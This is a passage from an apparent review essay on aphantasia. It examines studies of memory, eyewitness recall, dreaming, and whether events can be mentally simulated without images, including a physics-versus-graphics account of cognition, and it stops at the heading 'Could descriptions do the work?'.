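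In *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes*, Milton, Fulford and colleagues (2021) interviewed 24 people with aphantasia, 20 with ordinary imagery and 25 with hyperphantasia about one event from the past five years and one older event. The scorer did not know which group each person was in. Internal details made up 56% of what people with aphantasia said about the recent event, compared with 74% for people with ordinary imagery. For the older event, the figures were 48% and 69%. People with aphantasia gave at least as many external details about the recent event as people with ordinary imagery, so they were not simply less talkative.

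The groups did not differ reliably on standard memory tests, such as retelling a short story after half an hour, redrawing a complicated figure, or recognising words and faces. These tests use material people have just learned in the laboratory, and people may be able to remember much of it using words or a sense of layout.

Milton and colleagues also asked participants to imagine three hypothetical scenes (a tropical beach, a museum hall and a street market) and three events in their near future, such as next weekend. People with aphantasia scored far lower on both tasks. Differences between the three groups accounted for 73% of the variation in scores for the hypothetical scenes and 56% for the future events.

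These figures are less informative than they look because of how the researchers calculated the scores. Each description could earn up to 54 points, of which only 28 depended on its content. Another 8 came from participants' own ratings of how strongly they felt present and how much they could see. The last 18 depended on how vivid a picture the description produced in the scorer's mind. Someone who described a market in full but truthfully reported seeing nothing would lose four points for saying so. The totals are therefore low partly because participants lost points for the lack of imagery that defines aphantasia.

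*Memories with a blind mind* (Dawes, Keogh and colleagues, 2022) used a written version of the interview and came closer to measuring content alone. According to the British Psychological Society's *People with no mind's eye have less vivid and detailed memories* (2022), 30 people with aphantasia and 30 others each described six past events and six possible future ones. The aphantasic group gave fewer details about both, and the gap was largest for novel future events. The difference came from visual details, as the groups gave similar amounts of detail about sounds, smells, thoughts and emotions.

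In a study by Dawes and his co-authors, people without imagery could describe future events, but they said less about how things would look. The researchers concluded that such people have a "significantly reduced capacity to simulate the past and construct the future", which is a stronger claim than the results support. People who see nothing when they imagine a party may have little reason to mention the colour of the curtains, even if they could name one when asked.

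### Drawing a room from memory

Drawing lets researchers compare what people remember with what was there. In *Quantifying Aphantasia through drawing*, Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues (2020) showed photographs of a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room to 61 people with aphantasia and 52 with ordinary imagery. Participants saw each photograph for ten seconds and were not told what would follow. They then drew each room from memory with a computer mouse, and later drew it again while looking at the photograph. Almost 2,800 online workers scored the drawings.

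People with aphantasia drew an average of 4.98 objects per room from memory, compared with 6.32 for people without it. When copying, they drew slightly more objects than the others (20 compared with 18), so they were not worse at drawing or less willing to do it. Their drawings from memory were also less likely to contain colour (22% compared with 38%) and more likely to contain written labels (30% compared with 16%). One participant reported describing each photograph in words and remembering only seven to nine details that way.

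People with aphantasia placed the objects they did remember as accurately as people without it. In both groups, the average error was between 60 and 70 pixels in each direction, in pictures 500 pixels across. This fits Phillips's proposal that their spatial imagery is intact. They could have remembered that there was a ceiling fan by memorizing a list of words, but that would not so easily explain how they knew where to draw it.

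People with aphantasia also drew fewer objects that had not been in the photographs. Only 3 of their 176 drawings contained a false object, compared with 14 of 152 by people with ordinary imagery. In all three, the object came from one of the other photographs, whereas some people with ordinary imagery added objects often found in such rooms, like a piano in the living room.

The groups also differed in ways that could have affected the results. The people with aphantasia were about ten years older on average, and they spent 71 seconds on each drawing from memory, compared with 119 seconds for the others. They may have stopped sooner because they had nothing left to draw, or because they didn't expect to remember more.

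### Witnesses to a staged crime

In *Real-world implications of aphantasia*, Dando, Nahouli and colleagues (2023) showed sixty people with aphantasia and sixty with ordinary imagery a one-minute film in which two people run out of a shop with a man chasing them. Two days later, an interviewer asked participants what they remembered, first in their own words and then through questions about what they had mentioned. The researchers had listed 71 correct details.

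People with aphantasia gave 30% fewer correct details than the comparison group when recalling the event in their own words (17.3 compared with 24.6) and 21% fewer over the whole interview (29.8 compared with 37.9), but they made no more errors. But these averages combine three kinds of interview, each given to twenty people from each group. Some interviewers began by asking witnesses to close their eyes and picture the scene, a technique that police officers learn. Others asked them to sketch whatever reminded them of the event, and the rest gave no such help.

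| Start of the interview | Correct details in their own words: aphantasia / ordinary imagery | Correct details in the whole interview: aphantasia / ordinary imagery |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 20.0 / 20.1 | 31.9 / 35.1 |
| Picture the scene | 11.7 / 22.2 | 22.9 / 37.6 |
| Sketch the event | 20.2 / 32.0 | 34.7 / 41.0 |

Without help, the two groups recalled almost exactly the same amount in their own words. The gap appeared when sketching helped people with ordinary imagery but not those with aphantasia, and when the instruction to picture the scene made people with aphantasia recall much less. Dando and colleagues suggest that trying to visualise distracted them from whatever method they normally use. With only twenty people from each group in each type of interview, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in recall without help. Even so, the 30% figure reflects the interviewing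 technique as much as memory, and police officers should probably not ask witnesses with aphantasia to picture anything.

### Missing memories or cautious answers?

In the drawing experiment, people with ordinary imagery drew more real objects than people with aphantasia did, but also more false ones. A difference in caution could produce this result even if both groups remembered equally well. Suppose two people remember a kitchen equally well and each has a vague idea that it had a ceiling fan, but only one draws it. If they do the same with every vague idea, the one who draws them will end up with more real objects and more false ones. People with aphantasia might well be more cautious because they have no image to check a vague idea against.

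Caution explains the eyewitness results less well, because cautious people should have reported fewer errors as well as fewer correct details. But the interviewers told everyone not to guess, and people made only about four errors each, so a small reduction would have been hard to detect. In an experiment by Sharma, Blomkvist and colleagues (2026), 62 people explored two realistic virtual environments for five minutes and recalled them immediately or a day later. The groups again did not differ reliably in how many incorrect items they reported, although people with weak or no imagery differed from controls in how accurately they recalled items.

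Recognition tests reduce the problem, since people only have to judge what is in front of them. Both groups in Bainbridge's study recognised the photographs almost perfectly, but they only had to tell one kitchen from another. In *Decreased associative processing and memory confidence in aphantasia*, participants had to recognise which things had appeared together or where an object had been on the screen. People with aphantasia gave fewer answers that were both correct and highly confident. They may have remembered less or been less sure of what they remembered.

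Guillaume and Armand (2026), in *Remembering without mental imagery*, describe D.C., a man with aphantasia who recognised pairs of items normally when the two were related in meaning but failed completely when they were not. He seems to have had a real gap in memory, since caution in answering would probably have affected both kinds of pair. By contrast, Thorudottir, Asgeirsson and Sigurdardottir (2025), in *Visual imagery vividness appears to be independent of perceptual and memory precision*, expected people with weak imagery to remember details such as an object's colour less precisely, but their results did not support this.

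A better test would require people to answer every question, guessing if necessary, so that they could not choose how much to report. Researchers could show them a few hundred photographs and, a week later, ask questions with two possible answers, such as whether the kettle in a certain kitchen was red or blue. If people with aphantasia did as well as others, their sparse drawings and stories would probably reflect caution. If they did worse on colours and shapes but not on positions, they would be unable to retrieve some of what they had seen.

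Researchers should also show pairs of photographs that differ only in the kettle and ask which is the original. Someone might recognise the right kettle without being able to recall it, so doing badly on the verbal questions but well on the pictures would point to a problem with retrieval rather than storage. Testing people after a week would stop them relying on a short list of words they had been repeating to themselves. *The Impact of Visual Imagery Absence on Fine-Grained Memory for Object Colour* argues that easy tasks and coarse measures may have hidden real impairments, which is another reason to make such tests hard. Its first experiment therefore included meaningless objects, which are difficult to name.

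### The hippocampus and the visual cortex

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is essential for episodic memory. People with damage to it give few details about their past and have trouble imagining new scenes. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia*, a Bonn experiment by Monzel, Leelaarporn and colleagues, compared hippocampal activity in 14 people with aphantasia and 16 with ordinary imagery. In the scanner, participants saw a cue such as "a party", pressed a button when they had found a memory, and tried to relive it for the rest of the twelve-second trial. On other trials they did arithmetic.

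People with aphantasia took about as long as people with ordinary imagery to find a memory (3.4 seconds compared with 3.2), but called it vivid on only 20% of trials, compared with 86% for the other group. While remembering, they had less activity in the hippocampus and more in the visual cortex. In people with ordinary imagery, activity in the two regions was strongly linked, falling in one as it rose in the other, but this link was almost absent in people with aphantasia.

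The extra visual activity is surprising in people who report seeing no mental images. Monzel and Leelaarporn's team suggest that a noisy visual cortex might drown out the weak signals of a mental image. The lower activity in the hippocampus is harder to interpret, because it could explain why these people retrieved fewer details or result from having fewer details to put together. The samples were small, and the scans could not show which region was influencing the other.

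In interviews outside the scanner, the aphantasic group gave fewer internal details of every kind, including times, places, emotions and appearances. *Missing images*, a review of autobiographical memory in aphantasia and blindness, likewise describes a general loss of episodic detail. Both results conflict with Dawes's finding that only visual details were missing. The Bonn interviewers may have found gaps that Dawes missed, because they asked specifically about time, place, perception and emotion, whereas Dawes's participants wrote their own descriptions. The Bonn sample was also small, so a few people with very poor memories could have produced the broader deficit.

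### Is aphantasia a memory condition?

In 2023, Blomkvist proposed that aphantasia results from a malfunction in the episodic system, the processes that people use both to remember events and to imagine them. Her model, which she developed in her doctoral thesis, *Construction in Progress* (2021), extends the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, which already distinguished retrieving details from recombining them. She adds memory indices, which record where details are stored, and a mechanism that ranks candidate details and selects the most suitable.

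On this model, someone remembering a day at the beach first finds the index for that day, which leads to the colour of the sea, stored in one part of the brain, and the sound of the waves, stored in another. In aphantasia, the index or the process that follows it may fail to retrieve the visual details. That would explain why people with aphantasia have trouble remembering past events and imagining future ones. It also fits the weaker link between the hippocampus and the visual cortex.

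The theory has more difficulty with people who have aphantasia but remember their lives well. In Digard's survey, only one of the three classes was characterized by poor memory for personal events. In most people, the fault may affect only visual details, leaving them able to remember what happened and where, but then it is less clear why we should call it a fault in the episodic system. Someone who cannot imagine plain red stripes has failed at something that involves no event. Blomkvist could reply that the look of red stripes also has to come from memory. She has continued to support the theory, most recently in *Defending the episodic memory account of aphantasia* (2025).

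### Remembering without images

Many people with aphantasia can say what happened at a particular event, where and in what order. They seem to be counterexamples to an assumption philosophers have often made, that remembering an event involves having an image of it. In *Aphantasia, Unsymbolized Thinking and Conscious Thought* (2023), the philosopher Krempel argues that people can have conscious thoughts without any imagery. If so, a conscious memory of an event might not need imagery either.

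Participants with aphantasia could report, without an image, details of a one-minute film they had seen once, two days earlier, and the position of a fan in a photograph they had seen for ten seconds. Nobody had told them these things, so they must have kept information from a single experience. Someone who thinks remembering requires images could answer that these people know facts about their past without remembering it, like the man whose family told him about the rain. This is plausible for weddings, which people talk about for years, but much less plausible for the film and the photograph. Whether such recall counts as episodic memory depends on whether the term requires a feeling of reliving the event.

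Brons (2019) argues in *Aphantasia, SDAM, and Episodic Memory* that the term "episodic memory" covers several abilities that usually occur together. In his view, people with aphantasia or severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) may have personal memories that carry emotion even if they cannot re-experience the events. Daniela Palombo, Brian Levine and colleagues first described SDAM in 2015, in healthy people who manage well in daily life and know the main facts of their past but cannot relive any of it.

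Many people seem to have both aphantasia and severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM), but the conditions are distinct, and many people with aphantasia report no serious trouble remembering their past. The overlap complicates the interview results, because a group of fifteen or thirty people with aphantasia may include several with SDAM. Researchers could analyse those participants separately to check whether the rest still differ from people without aphantasia.

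### Less detail is not less foresight

People with aphantasia seem to do worst when they cannot rely on what they already know. Their descriptions were least detailed for novel future events, and D.C. failed only with unrelated pairs. In Li's route experiment, the difference disappeared for roads that people used often, where the 65 with aphantasia recalled as many sensory details as the 72 controls. Repeated experience may let people know what a place looks like without picturing it. They cannot have built up such knowledge of an event that has never happened, so people with aphantasia would probably describe it in less sensory detail.

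These studies don't show that people with aphantasia consider fewer possibilities or look less far ahead. Milton asked everyone to imagine three future events and Dawes asked for six, and the scores measured only how richly people described each one. A woman deciding whether to accept a job abroad could work out what would happen to her pension, her children's schooling and her marriage over the next ten years without picturing the new office. To find out whether people with aphantasia do this less, researchers would have to give them an open decision like hers and count how many separate outcomes they raise, how many actions they compare and how many steps ahead they follow each one.

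## Why do many people with aphantasia dream in pictures?

The studies of memory and future thinking tested people who were awake and trying to bring something to mind. Dreaming doesn't require such effort, and many people who can't picture a friend's face while awake say they see faces in their dreams. If they are right, their brains can produce visual experiences without input from the eyes, and we need to explain why they can't do this deliberately.

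### What people say about their dreams

The first evidence came from the 21 people who recognised themselves in the *Discover* article about MX. Zeman, Dewar and Della Sala (2015), in *Lives without imagery*, reported that 17 of them had images in their dreams. Ten had involuntary images while awake, usually brief flashes. Ten of the eleven people who reported no imagery at all on the VVIQ still had involuntary images in dreams or while awake.

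In *Phantasia*, Zeman, Milton and colleagues (2020) analysed questionnaires from 2,000 people with lifelong aphantasia, all of whom scored 23 or less on the VVIQ, and compared this group with 200 people with average imagery and 200 with hyperphantasia.

| Group | Dream in pictures | Dream without pictures | Do not dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aphantasia | 63.4% | 20.7% | 7.5% |
| Average imagery | 89% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
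| Hyperphantasia | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

The rows add up to less than 100%, presumably because some answers fitted none of these categories. People who dreamed without pictures said their dreams were made up of stories, text, concepts, sounds or emotions.

Some people who say they never dream may just forget their dreams. If we leave out everyone who says they never dream, about three quarters of people with aphantasia dream in pictures, compared with 93% of people with average imagery. The comparison group was about 15 years older on average, and dream recall tends to decline with age, so the real gap is probably larger.

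The survey in which people with aphantasia rated their own memory and future thinking also asked about dreams. The 267 people with aphantasia reported fewer dreams than 203 people of similar age, and their dreams had less sensory detail. They were also less aware that they were dreaming and had less control over what happened. But they described the spatial features of their dreams as about equally complex, and they said they spent more time thinking in them. Their dreams therefore resemble their waking imagery, which keeps the layout of things without their appearance. The spatial result depends on the comparison group, however. A group of 193 students, who were about 15 years younger, reported richer dreams than the same people with aphantasia in every respect, including spatial features.

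In the most recent study, Derek Arnold, Loren Bouyer and Merlin Monzel compared waking imagery and dreams across several senses. They surveyed 205 people, 84 of whom had visual aphantasia (Esra Öz, ScienceAlert, 2026). Arnold and Bouyer have aphantasia themselves, but Arnold can imagine sounds and Bouyer can imagine touch. Each felt that their dreams contained the same sensations they could imagine while awake.

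In the aphantasia group, 46% said they always had visual experiences in their dreams, and about 8% said they never did. People in this group with slightly stronger waking imagery did not dream in pictures more often, although a correlation would be hard to detect among people whose imagery scores are all low. People who imagined sounds or had inner speech more often while awake also tended to have these experiences more often in dreams, but the relationship was weak to moderate.

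The 8% is much lower than the 20.7% in the earlier survey. Someone who has had one or two visual dreams in her life might say she dreams without pictures, but could not truthfully answer "never". People with aphantasia were also more likely than others to be unsure what their dreams contained.

### Losing imagery and losing visual dreams

When MX lost his imagery, he also stopped having visual dreams. He later regained them, along with involuntary flashes of imagery, but he still could not visualise at will (Whiteley, 2020, *Aphantasia, imagination and dreaming*). Zeman's group concluded that dreaming and deliberate visualising depend on brain networks that only partly overlap.

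Other cases are less clear. Knowles, Jones and Zeman (2021), in *Acquired aphantasia in 88 cases*, collected reports from people who had lost their imagery, but only 28 mentioned their dreams. About half of these had lost visual dreaming, a third still had it, and the rest had fainter visual dreams. *The architect who lost the ability to imagine* cites an earlier review by Martha Farah, which found that loss of visual dreaming was the only other deficit that consistently accompanied the loss of imagery.

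Farah also distinguished between two ways of losing imagery, which could explain why patients differ. Some patients lose their stored knowledge of how things look, so they also have trouble recognising objects. Others keep this knowledge but can't use it to generate an image. We would expect the first kind of damage to also remove pictures from dreams, while the second might not affect dreams. Researchers could test this by checking whether patients who lost their visual dreams are also worse at recognising objects.

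### Does aphantasia spare involuntary images?

The usual explanation is that aphantasia affects only the images people try to form. Monzel and colleagues describe a model in which deliberate imagery begins in the frontal cortex, which prompts the temporal lobe to retrieve how something looks. The brain then sends this information back to the visual areas, roughly reversing the order of events in seeing. Zeman and colleagues suggest that dreams begin elsewhere, with signals from the brain stem. If aphantasia disrupts the frontal end of the process, dreams could bypass the disruption. *The Phenomenology of Offline Perception* similarly infers from visual dreams that the disturbance lies at a higher level than the sensory cortex.

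That explanation may be incomplete, because it implies that all kinds of involuntary imagery should be normal in people with aphantasia. Krempel and Monzel (2024), in *Aphantasia and involuntary imagery*, point out that several kinds are weaker, including the images in dreams, and that many studies don't make clear which kind of imagery they are measuring. They find no evidence that involuntary imagery is preserved, which is why they want the broader definition mentioned earlier.

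Other work supports them to some extent. In *Fewer intrusive memories in aphantasia*, Keogh, Wicken and Pearson (2023) used distressing film footage as a laboratory model of trauma and had viewers later report any involuntary memories of it. People with aphantasia reported fewer. *Don't think of a pink elephant* (2025) found that people whose deliberate images are more intense can also be more prone to involuntary ones. The lack of priming in the task that never mentioned imagery offers similar support.

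In their own experiment, Krempel and Monzel found that people with aphantasia tended to have less intense afterimages, the patches of colour that linger after someone stares at something bright. This result is harder to interpret because afterimages depend largely on adaptation in the eye, and so may have little in common with dreams or memories.

Their conclusion also goes too far if "preserved" only means that the person still has such images. MX had visual dreams again while he could not visualise, and many people with lifelong aphantasia say they always dream in pictures. Group averages can't show whether these dreams are as vivid as other people's. The average for people with aphantasia can be low because all their dreams are a little fainter, or because a minority has no visual dreams and the rest have ordinary ones. Researchers would need to compare only those who dream in pictures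 with similar people who have ordinary imagery.

Sleep might also make both voluntary and involuntary images easier to form. Monzel and colleagues describe computer models by Sulfaro's group in which mental images compete with what the eyes are seeing. An image too weak to be experienced during the day might be experienced at night, when the eyes send little input. If so, closing the eyes should help too. In the 2020 survey, people with aphantasia were less likely than people with average imagery to say that opening or closing their eyes affected their images. This is slight evidence against the explanation, but people who have no images with their eyes open or closed would have no difference to report, and closing the eyes changes the brain much less than falling asleep does.

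### Are dreams a kind of imagining?

Philosophers disagree about what kind of experience a dream is. Some hold that dreams are hallucinations, so dreaming of the white cliffs of Dover is the same kind of experience as seeing them. Others hold that dreaming of the cliffs is like imagining them with one's eyes closed. Whiteley argues that aphantasia counts against Jonathan Ichikawa's version of the second view, which holds that all imagining is something people do and is subject to their will.

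Her argument concerns four claims:

1. People with aphantasia cannot generate visual images and experience them by an act of their own.
2. The pictures in dreams are images of exactly that kind.
3. Dream reports are accurate, so people with aphantasia who report visual dreams really have them.
4. A theory of dreams has to fit evidence of this sort.

The first three claims cannot all be true, and Whiteley thinks Ichikawa should give up the second. Ichikawa could reject the third or fourth, but his own argument depends on them. He cites David Foulkes, who collected children's dream reports over five years and found that frequent, rich dreams went with good visual and spatial skills, and Mark Solms's study of neurological patients, in which those who lost the pictures in their dreams had also lost their waking imagery. Whiteley points out that only two of the 186 patients fit this description.

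Ichikawa has an answer, because he doesn't think people need to succeed in controlling what they imagine. Someone with a tune stuck in her head can try to get rid of it, and he thinks being able to try is enough to make the tune subject to her will, even if she fails. A dream could be subject to the will in the same weak sense. Whiteley replies that it makes just as much sense to try to get rid of a hallucination. If so, this test can't distinguish imagining from hallucinating, which Ichikawa needs it to do.

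A better reply, which Whiteley recommends, is that dreaming is involuntary imagining. Brian O'Shaughnessy and Matthew Soteriou have defended versions of this view, holding that ordinary dreamers cannot direct their own thoughts, although it may seem to them that they are deciding and judging. Someone could then be unable to visualise on purpose and still have images involuntarily. This seems right about aphantasia, so visual dreams count only against the claim that imagining is always an act. But anyone who gives up that claim needs another way to distinguish imagining from hallucinating, or there may be little difference between calling dreams imaginings and calling them hallucinations.

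On the hallucination view, dreaming has no close connection to imagining, so it is unclear why people with aphantasia are less likely to dream in pictures. Whiteley suggests that those who don't dream in pictures may have the most extreme aphantasia. Later evidence gives this little support, since waking imagery did not predict visual dreaming within the aphantasia group in Arnold's study. Zeman's 2020 survey also found broadly similar results for people who scored 16 and people who scored 17 to 23.

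Whiteley proposes testing the involuntary view with lucid dreams, in which people know they are dreaming and can sometimes change what happens. Suppose a woman who can't picture a horse while awake decides in a dream to see one, and a horse appears. She would have produced an image on purpose, so at least some dreams would not be purely involuntary. This would also count against the usual explanation of aphantasia, because her difficulty would be with producing images while awake, not with producing them on purpose. If people with aphantasia can rarely learn to do this, while others can, both the explanation and the involuntary view would gain support. Whiteley knew of no reported cases in 2020. People with aphantasia report less awareness and control in their dreams, which fits her prediction, but the survey combined the two in one score, and someone can know she is dreaming without being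 able to make a horse appear.

### Can people remember whether a dream had pictures?

All of this relies on what people remember after waking. Dream memories fade quickly, and *Unlocking Dreams and Dreamless Sleep* warns that waiting until morning to record them can make reports inaccurate. The problem may be worse in aphantasia. A man who can't picture last night's dream has to rely on knowing that it was visual, just as he knows he saw his kitchen yesterday. He might forget the pictures and remember only the story, or assume there were pictures because he remembers running from a dog.

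If people with aphantasia forget visual detail, their dreams are richer than the surveys suggest, and the reported gap between their dreams and other people's is partly a difference in memory. If they infer pictures from the plot, the surveys overstate how many of them dream visually. This second error is less likely in people who describe a striking contrast between their dreams and their waking thoughts, as many who wrote to Zeman's group did. It also seems unlikely for MX, who noticed his visual dreams disappear and return.

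Waking people during the night would reduce both errors. People woken from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, report a dream about 80% of the time. Researchers could wake people with and without aphantasia at this stage and immediately ask what they had experienced. They should ask whether the person saw pictures, and for details such as the colour of a coat or which side of a room was lit. This would also show whether the 7.5% who say they never dream are forgetting their dreams.

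### Who has no images at all?

If the reports are broadly right, most people with aphantasia lack imagery only while awake. Someone who sees faces in her dreams has a brain that can produce visual experience from within, so she is not an example of a person who is conscious without ever having had an image. Her case can still show that people can solve a planning problem without experiencing an image while they work on it, because the previous night's dreams don't help solve it.

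The strongest cases for that claim are people who report no waking images, not even flashes, and no pictures in their dreams. The one in five whose dreams lack pictures are better candidates than those who say they never dream, because they remember something of their dreams and can describe it. They may still have sounds or other sensations, so only those who also lack imagery in every other sense would be examples of a mind with no sensory imagery. The VVIQ doesn't identify these people, so researchers who want to study them would have to ask about flashes, dreams and the other senses when recruiting, then check the answers about dreams by waking people at night.

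## Can a mind simulate events without images?

A woman who has no mental images, awake or dreaming, still moves a glass away from the edge of a table. She seems to know what would happen if her elbow hit it. She may have simulated the fall in her mind, or she may remember that glasses near edges get broken. If she did simulate it, it is unclear what that involved, since people with ordinary imagery would describe it as seeing the glass fall in their mind.

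### Stepping a scene forward and rendering it

A generative model has two parts that are easy to confuse because they seem to work together in most people. The transition model, p(next state | state, action), gives the probability of each next state of the world, given its present state and a person's action. The observation model, p(sensation | state), gives the probability of what a person would sense in a given state. Simulation needs only the transition model, while rendering, which turns a simulated state into sensory detail such as a picture, uses the observation model.

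Suppose a ball rolls off a coffee table 45 cm high at 100 cm per second. Three changing numbers are enough to describe its state: its distance from the table, its height and its falling speed. In each tenth of a second, it moves another 10 cm outwards and drops by 5 cm plus a tenth of its current falling speed. Its falling speed then increases by 100 cm per second (rounding gravity slightly).

| Time (seconds) | Distance from table (cm) | Height (cm) | Falling speed (cm per second) |
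|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 25 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0 | 300 |

The ball lands 30 cm from the table, and we can work this out without drawing anything or deciding what colour the ball is. For a harder push, we start again with an outward speed of 200 cm per second and get 60 cm. If we only know that the speed is between 80 and 120 cm per second, we can run the model several times and find that the ball lands between 24 and 36 cm away.

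To picture the ball after 0.2 seconds, we would also need its colour, the lighting and the viewer's position. The observation model might then produce a small red disc in front of a table leg. It would produce a different picture of the same state for a viewer lying on the floor.

The probability of a whole run, including everything someone would sense along the way, is a product with two factors for each step:

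p(next state | state, action) × p(sensation | next state)

To predict where the ball lands regardless of how it looks, we add up the probabilities of all possible sensations at each step. The sum is always 1, so the second factor drops out and the prediction is the same with or without an observation model.

A plan has to include predictions of what the person will sense if later actions depend on it. A driver who plans to turn left when she sees the church has to predict when it will come into view, but she doesn't need to picture it. Questions about appearance itself, such as whether new curtains will clash with the sofa, are harder to answer without an image.

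A system can therefore simulate many events without images. Whether human minds do so is an empirical question.

### Physics and graphics

Video games usually split this work between two engines. A physics engine simulates where objects are and how they move, and a graphics engine renders the result as images. Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition*, propose that human thinking has the same basic division. They link simulation roughly to the dorsal stream, which runs from the visual cortex to the parietal lobe and helps guide action. They link rendering to the ventral stream, which runs to the temporal lobe and helps people recognise objects.

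According to Ullman's *Intuitive Physics* (2026), someone looking at a tower of blocks first "derenders" it, turning the visual scene into a set of objects with positions and physical properties. The mind then simulates how these objects move, step by step. Picturing the new state is optional, and on this view it is the only part of the process that people with aphantasia can't do. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Imagination*, Ullman said that "the underlying scene is there, but the last-mile rendering isn't happening".

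Ullman thinks most people picture things in less detail than they think they do. In one set of experiments, participants imagined a person knocking a ball off a table. According to Scientific American's *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches*, nearly everyone could describe sizes and shapes, but not what the person was wearing. Ullman compares this to lazy evaluation, a programming technique that delays a calculation until its result is needed. Someone who has imagined a strawberry may say it was red only because they know strawberries are red.

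These results suggest that people work out the layout of a scene before its colours, but the layout could still be a picture. Stephen Kosslyn, the best-known defender of picture-like images, also held that people begin with a "skeletal" image of the overall shape and add details as they need them.

Ullman's other example is counting the windows in one's house. Most people say they look around the house in their mind's eye. People with aphantasia pause, report seeing nothing, and give the right number. He concludes that people with imagery are fooling themselves when they think the pictures help, because an underlying nonvisual framework produces the answer.

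People with aphantasia could be counting windows by a different method, such as remembering that the kitchen has two and the hall has one, so their success doesn't show that images are useless to people who have them. In Zeman's 2020 survey, those who scored 16 on the VVIQ were especially likely to say they had counted without visualising. There is also some evidence that images help people who have them. Irrelevant visual input disrupted visual memory in people with strong imagery, which should not have happened if their images played no part in remembering.

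### Why would the brain render anything?

If simulation can do so much without images, it is puzzling that most people have them. Balaban and Ullman ask why anyone would waste energy producing images that don't matter. Zeman, Digard and colleagues (2026) reply in *Rendering aphantasia into the social realm* that images probably do matter, mainly in social life.

Zeman's group suggests that physical simulation mainly helps people deal with objects, while imagery helps them understand and cooperate with each other. The group starts from the finding that people with aphantasia tend to have less vivid memories of their own lives. Reliving the past helps people keep a sense of who they are and share memories with others, which strengthens their relationships. People with aphantasia are also less absorbed by fiction on average, report less empathy when someone merely describes a mishap, such as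 falling down the stairs, and are slower to recognise other people's emotions. Aphantasia is associated with autism and with alexithymia, difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings.

The letter adds that imagery is neither necessary nor sufficient for empathy, that many people with aphantasia are artists, and that imagery may have other uses, such as guiding visual search. The evidence for a social function is thin. Most of it is correlational and cannot show what imagery evolved to do. Some empathy questionnaires may also partly measure imagery, a problem that Monzel, one of the letter's co-authors, had raised in 2023.

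The link with alexithymia now looks especially doubtful. Delem (2026), in *The Linear Relationship Between Visual Imagery and Alexithymia Breaks When Imagery Is Absent*, pooled data from five studies and found that people with no visual imagery were no more alexithymic than people with typical imagery. If people needed mental pictures to understand their own feelings, those with none should have had the most trouble.

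*Emotion may indirectly link rendering and social reasoning* (2026), the letter printed after Zeman's, suggests a weaker connection in its title. This seems plausible, since people with aphantasia showed a flat skin response to frightening stories. Mental images might make an imagined event more moving without making the prediction more accurate. A man without imagery who is wondering whether to give his sister bad news could correctly predict that she would cry, yet be less upset by the thought than someone who pictured it.

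### Spatial imagery

Phillips also thinks that people with aphantasia lack only part of what most people have, but he would not call their thinking imageless. On his account, most of them lack visual-object imagery, such as imagery of the colour and brightness of a sunset, but have spatial imagery. Someone solving the stockings puzzle could imagine moving each ball with a different finger.

This would explain both groups of findings. If a person cannot imagine brightness or colour, her pupils should not respond to imagined light, and trying to imagine red or green patterns should not prime rivalry. Spatial imagery alone is also unlikely to make anyone sweat. Rotation, spatial span and the stockings puzzle, by contrast, need only locations and movements. People with aphantasia don't report their spatial imagery on the VVIQ because the questionnaire compares images with normal vision.

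Some of the best evidence that visual and spatial imagery are separate comes from people with brain damage. Phillips describes a patient whom Martha Farah and her colleagues studied in 1988. He performed normally on mental rotation, scanning an imagined map and remembering positions in a grid, but very badly when he had to remember the colours of things, compare their sizes or say what kinds of tails animals have. Other patients have shown the opposite pattern, with good visual imagery and poor spatial imagery.

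Healthy people show a similar separation between spatial and visual imagery when they do two tasks at once. Following the location of a sound while blindfolded interferes with spatial imagery, whereas a visual task that isn't spatial interferes with visual imagery. People born blind also take longer to mentally rotate shapes through larger angles, presumably using imagery related to touch, so the rise in response time does not require anything visual.

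Phillips also argues that people are aware of their spatial imagery. In a 2003 study by Dean and Morris, performance on mental rotation correlated with how easily people said they could imagine the particular shape in the test turning, but not with their VVIQ scores. The participants were not selected for aphantasia, so the result shows that people's reports can reflect the imagery they use in rotation, but does not establish that people with aphantasia experience such imagery.

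Phillips's explanation of the rivalry results is less convincing. He explains good memory for tilt in aphantasia by proposing that people can represent the tilt of stripes with spatial imagery. But the red and green patterns differ in direction as well as colour, so if he is right, one might expect imagining horizontal stripes to favour the horizontal pattern even without any colour. People with aphantasia also showed no benefit in Purkart's task, which asked only about the direction of stripes.

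Phillips could answer that an abstract sense of direction does not affect the parts of the visual system that determine what someone sees in rivalry. This may well be true, but then we need a way to detect spatial imagery other than success on the tasks it is supposed to explain. His category is also very broad. It includes imagery of touch and movement, sketchy visual imagery, and imagery that belongs to no particular sense. If people who report no imagery in any sense, including movement, are as good at mentally rotating shapes as people who lack only visual imagery, then imagined grasping is probably not the explanation. This assumes that their reports are accurate.

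### Schematic images

In a related account, *Imagery without Pictures*, the philosopher Lu Teng (2026) questions the assumption that a visual image always feels like a faded perception. She argues that much of ordinary people's visual imagery is "schematic", and compares it to seeing a cat partly behind a curtain. The viewer has some sense of the whole cat, although the hidden part has no visible colour or texture. Teng suggests that this kind of imagery can also help explain aphantasia.

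Teng and Phillips both think people with aphantasia can have conscious imagery that does not look like anything in the usual sense. Phillips thinks it may come from touch or movement, while Teng describes forms of *visual* imagery. Teng also thinks this imagery has to explain more. She writes that people with aphantasia succeed "also on tasks that specifically require visual imagery" (quoted in Stephen Downes's 2026 commentary on her article *Conscious schematic imagery in aphantasia*).

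The two accounts differ most over colour. In Liu and Bartolomeo's experiment, people with aphantasia correctly judged which of two foods was darker or lighter. The foods included bananas, oranges, cauliflowers and courgettes. According to Phillips, they could have relied on general knowledge, in which case these judgements are not evidence for visual imagery of any kind. A better test would use shades that people have seen but never described.

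If either account is right, people with aphantasia simulate events with images of a kind, only not with picture-like ones.

### Could descriptions do the work?

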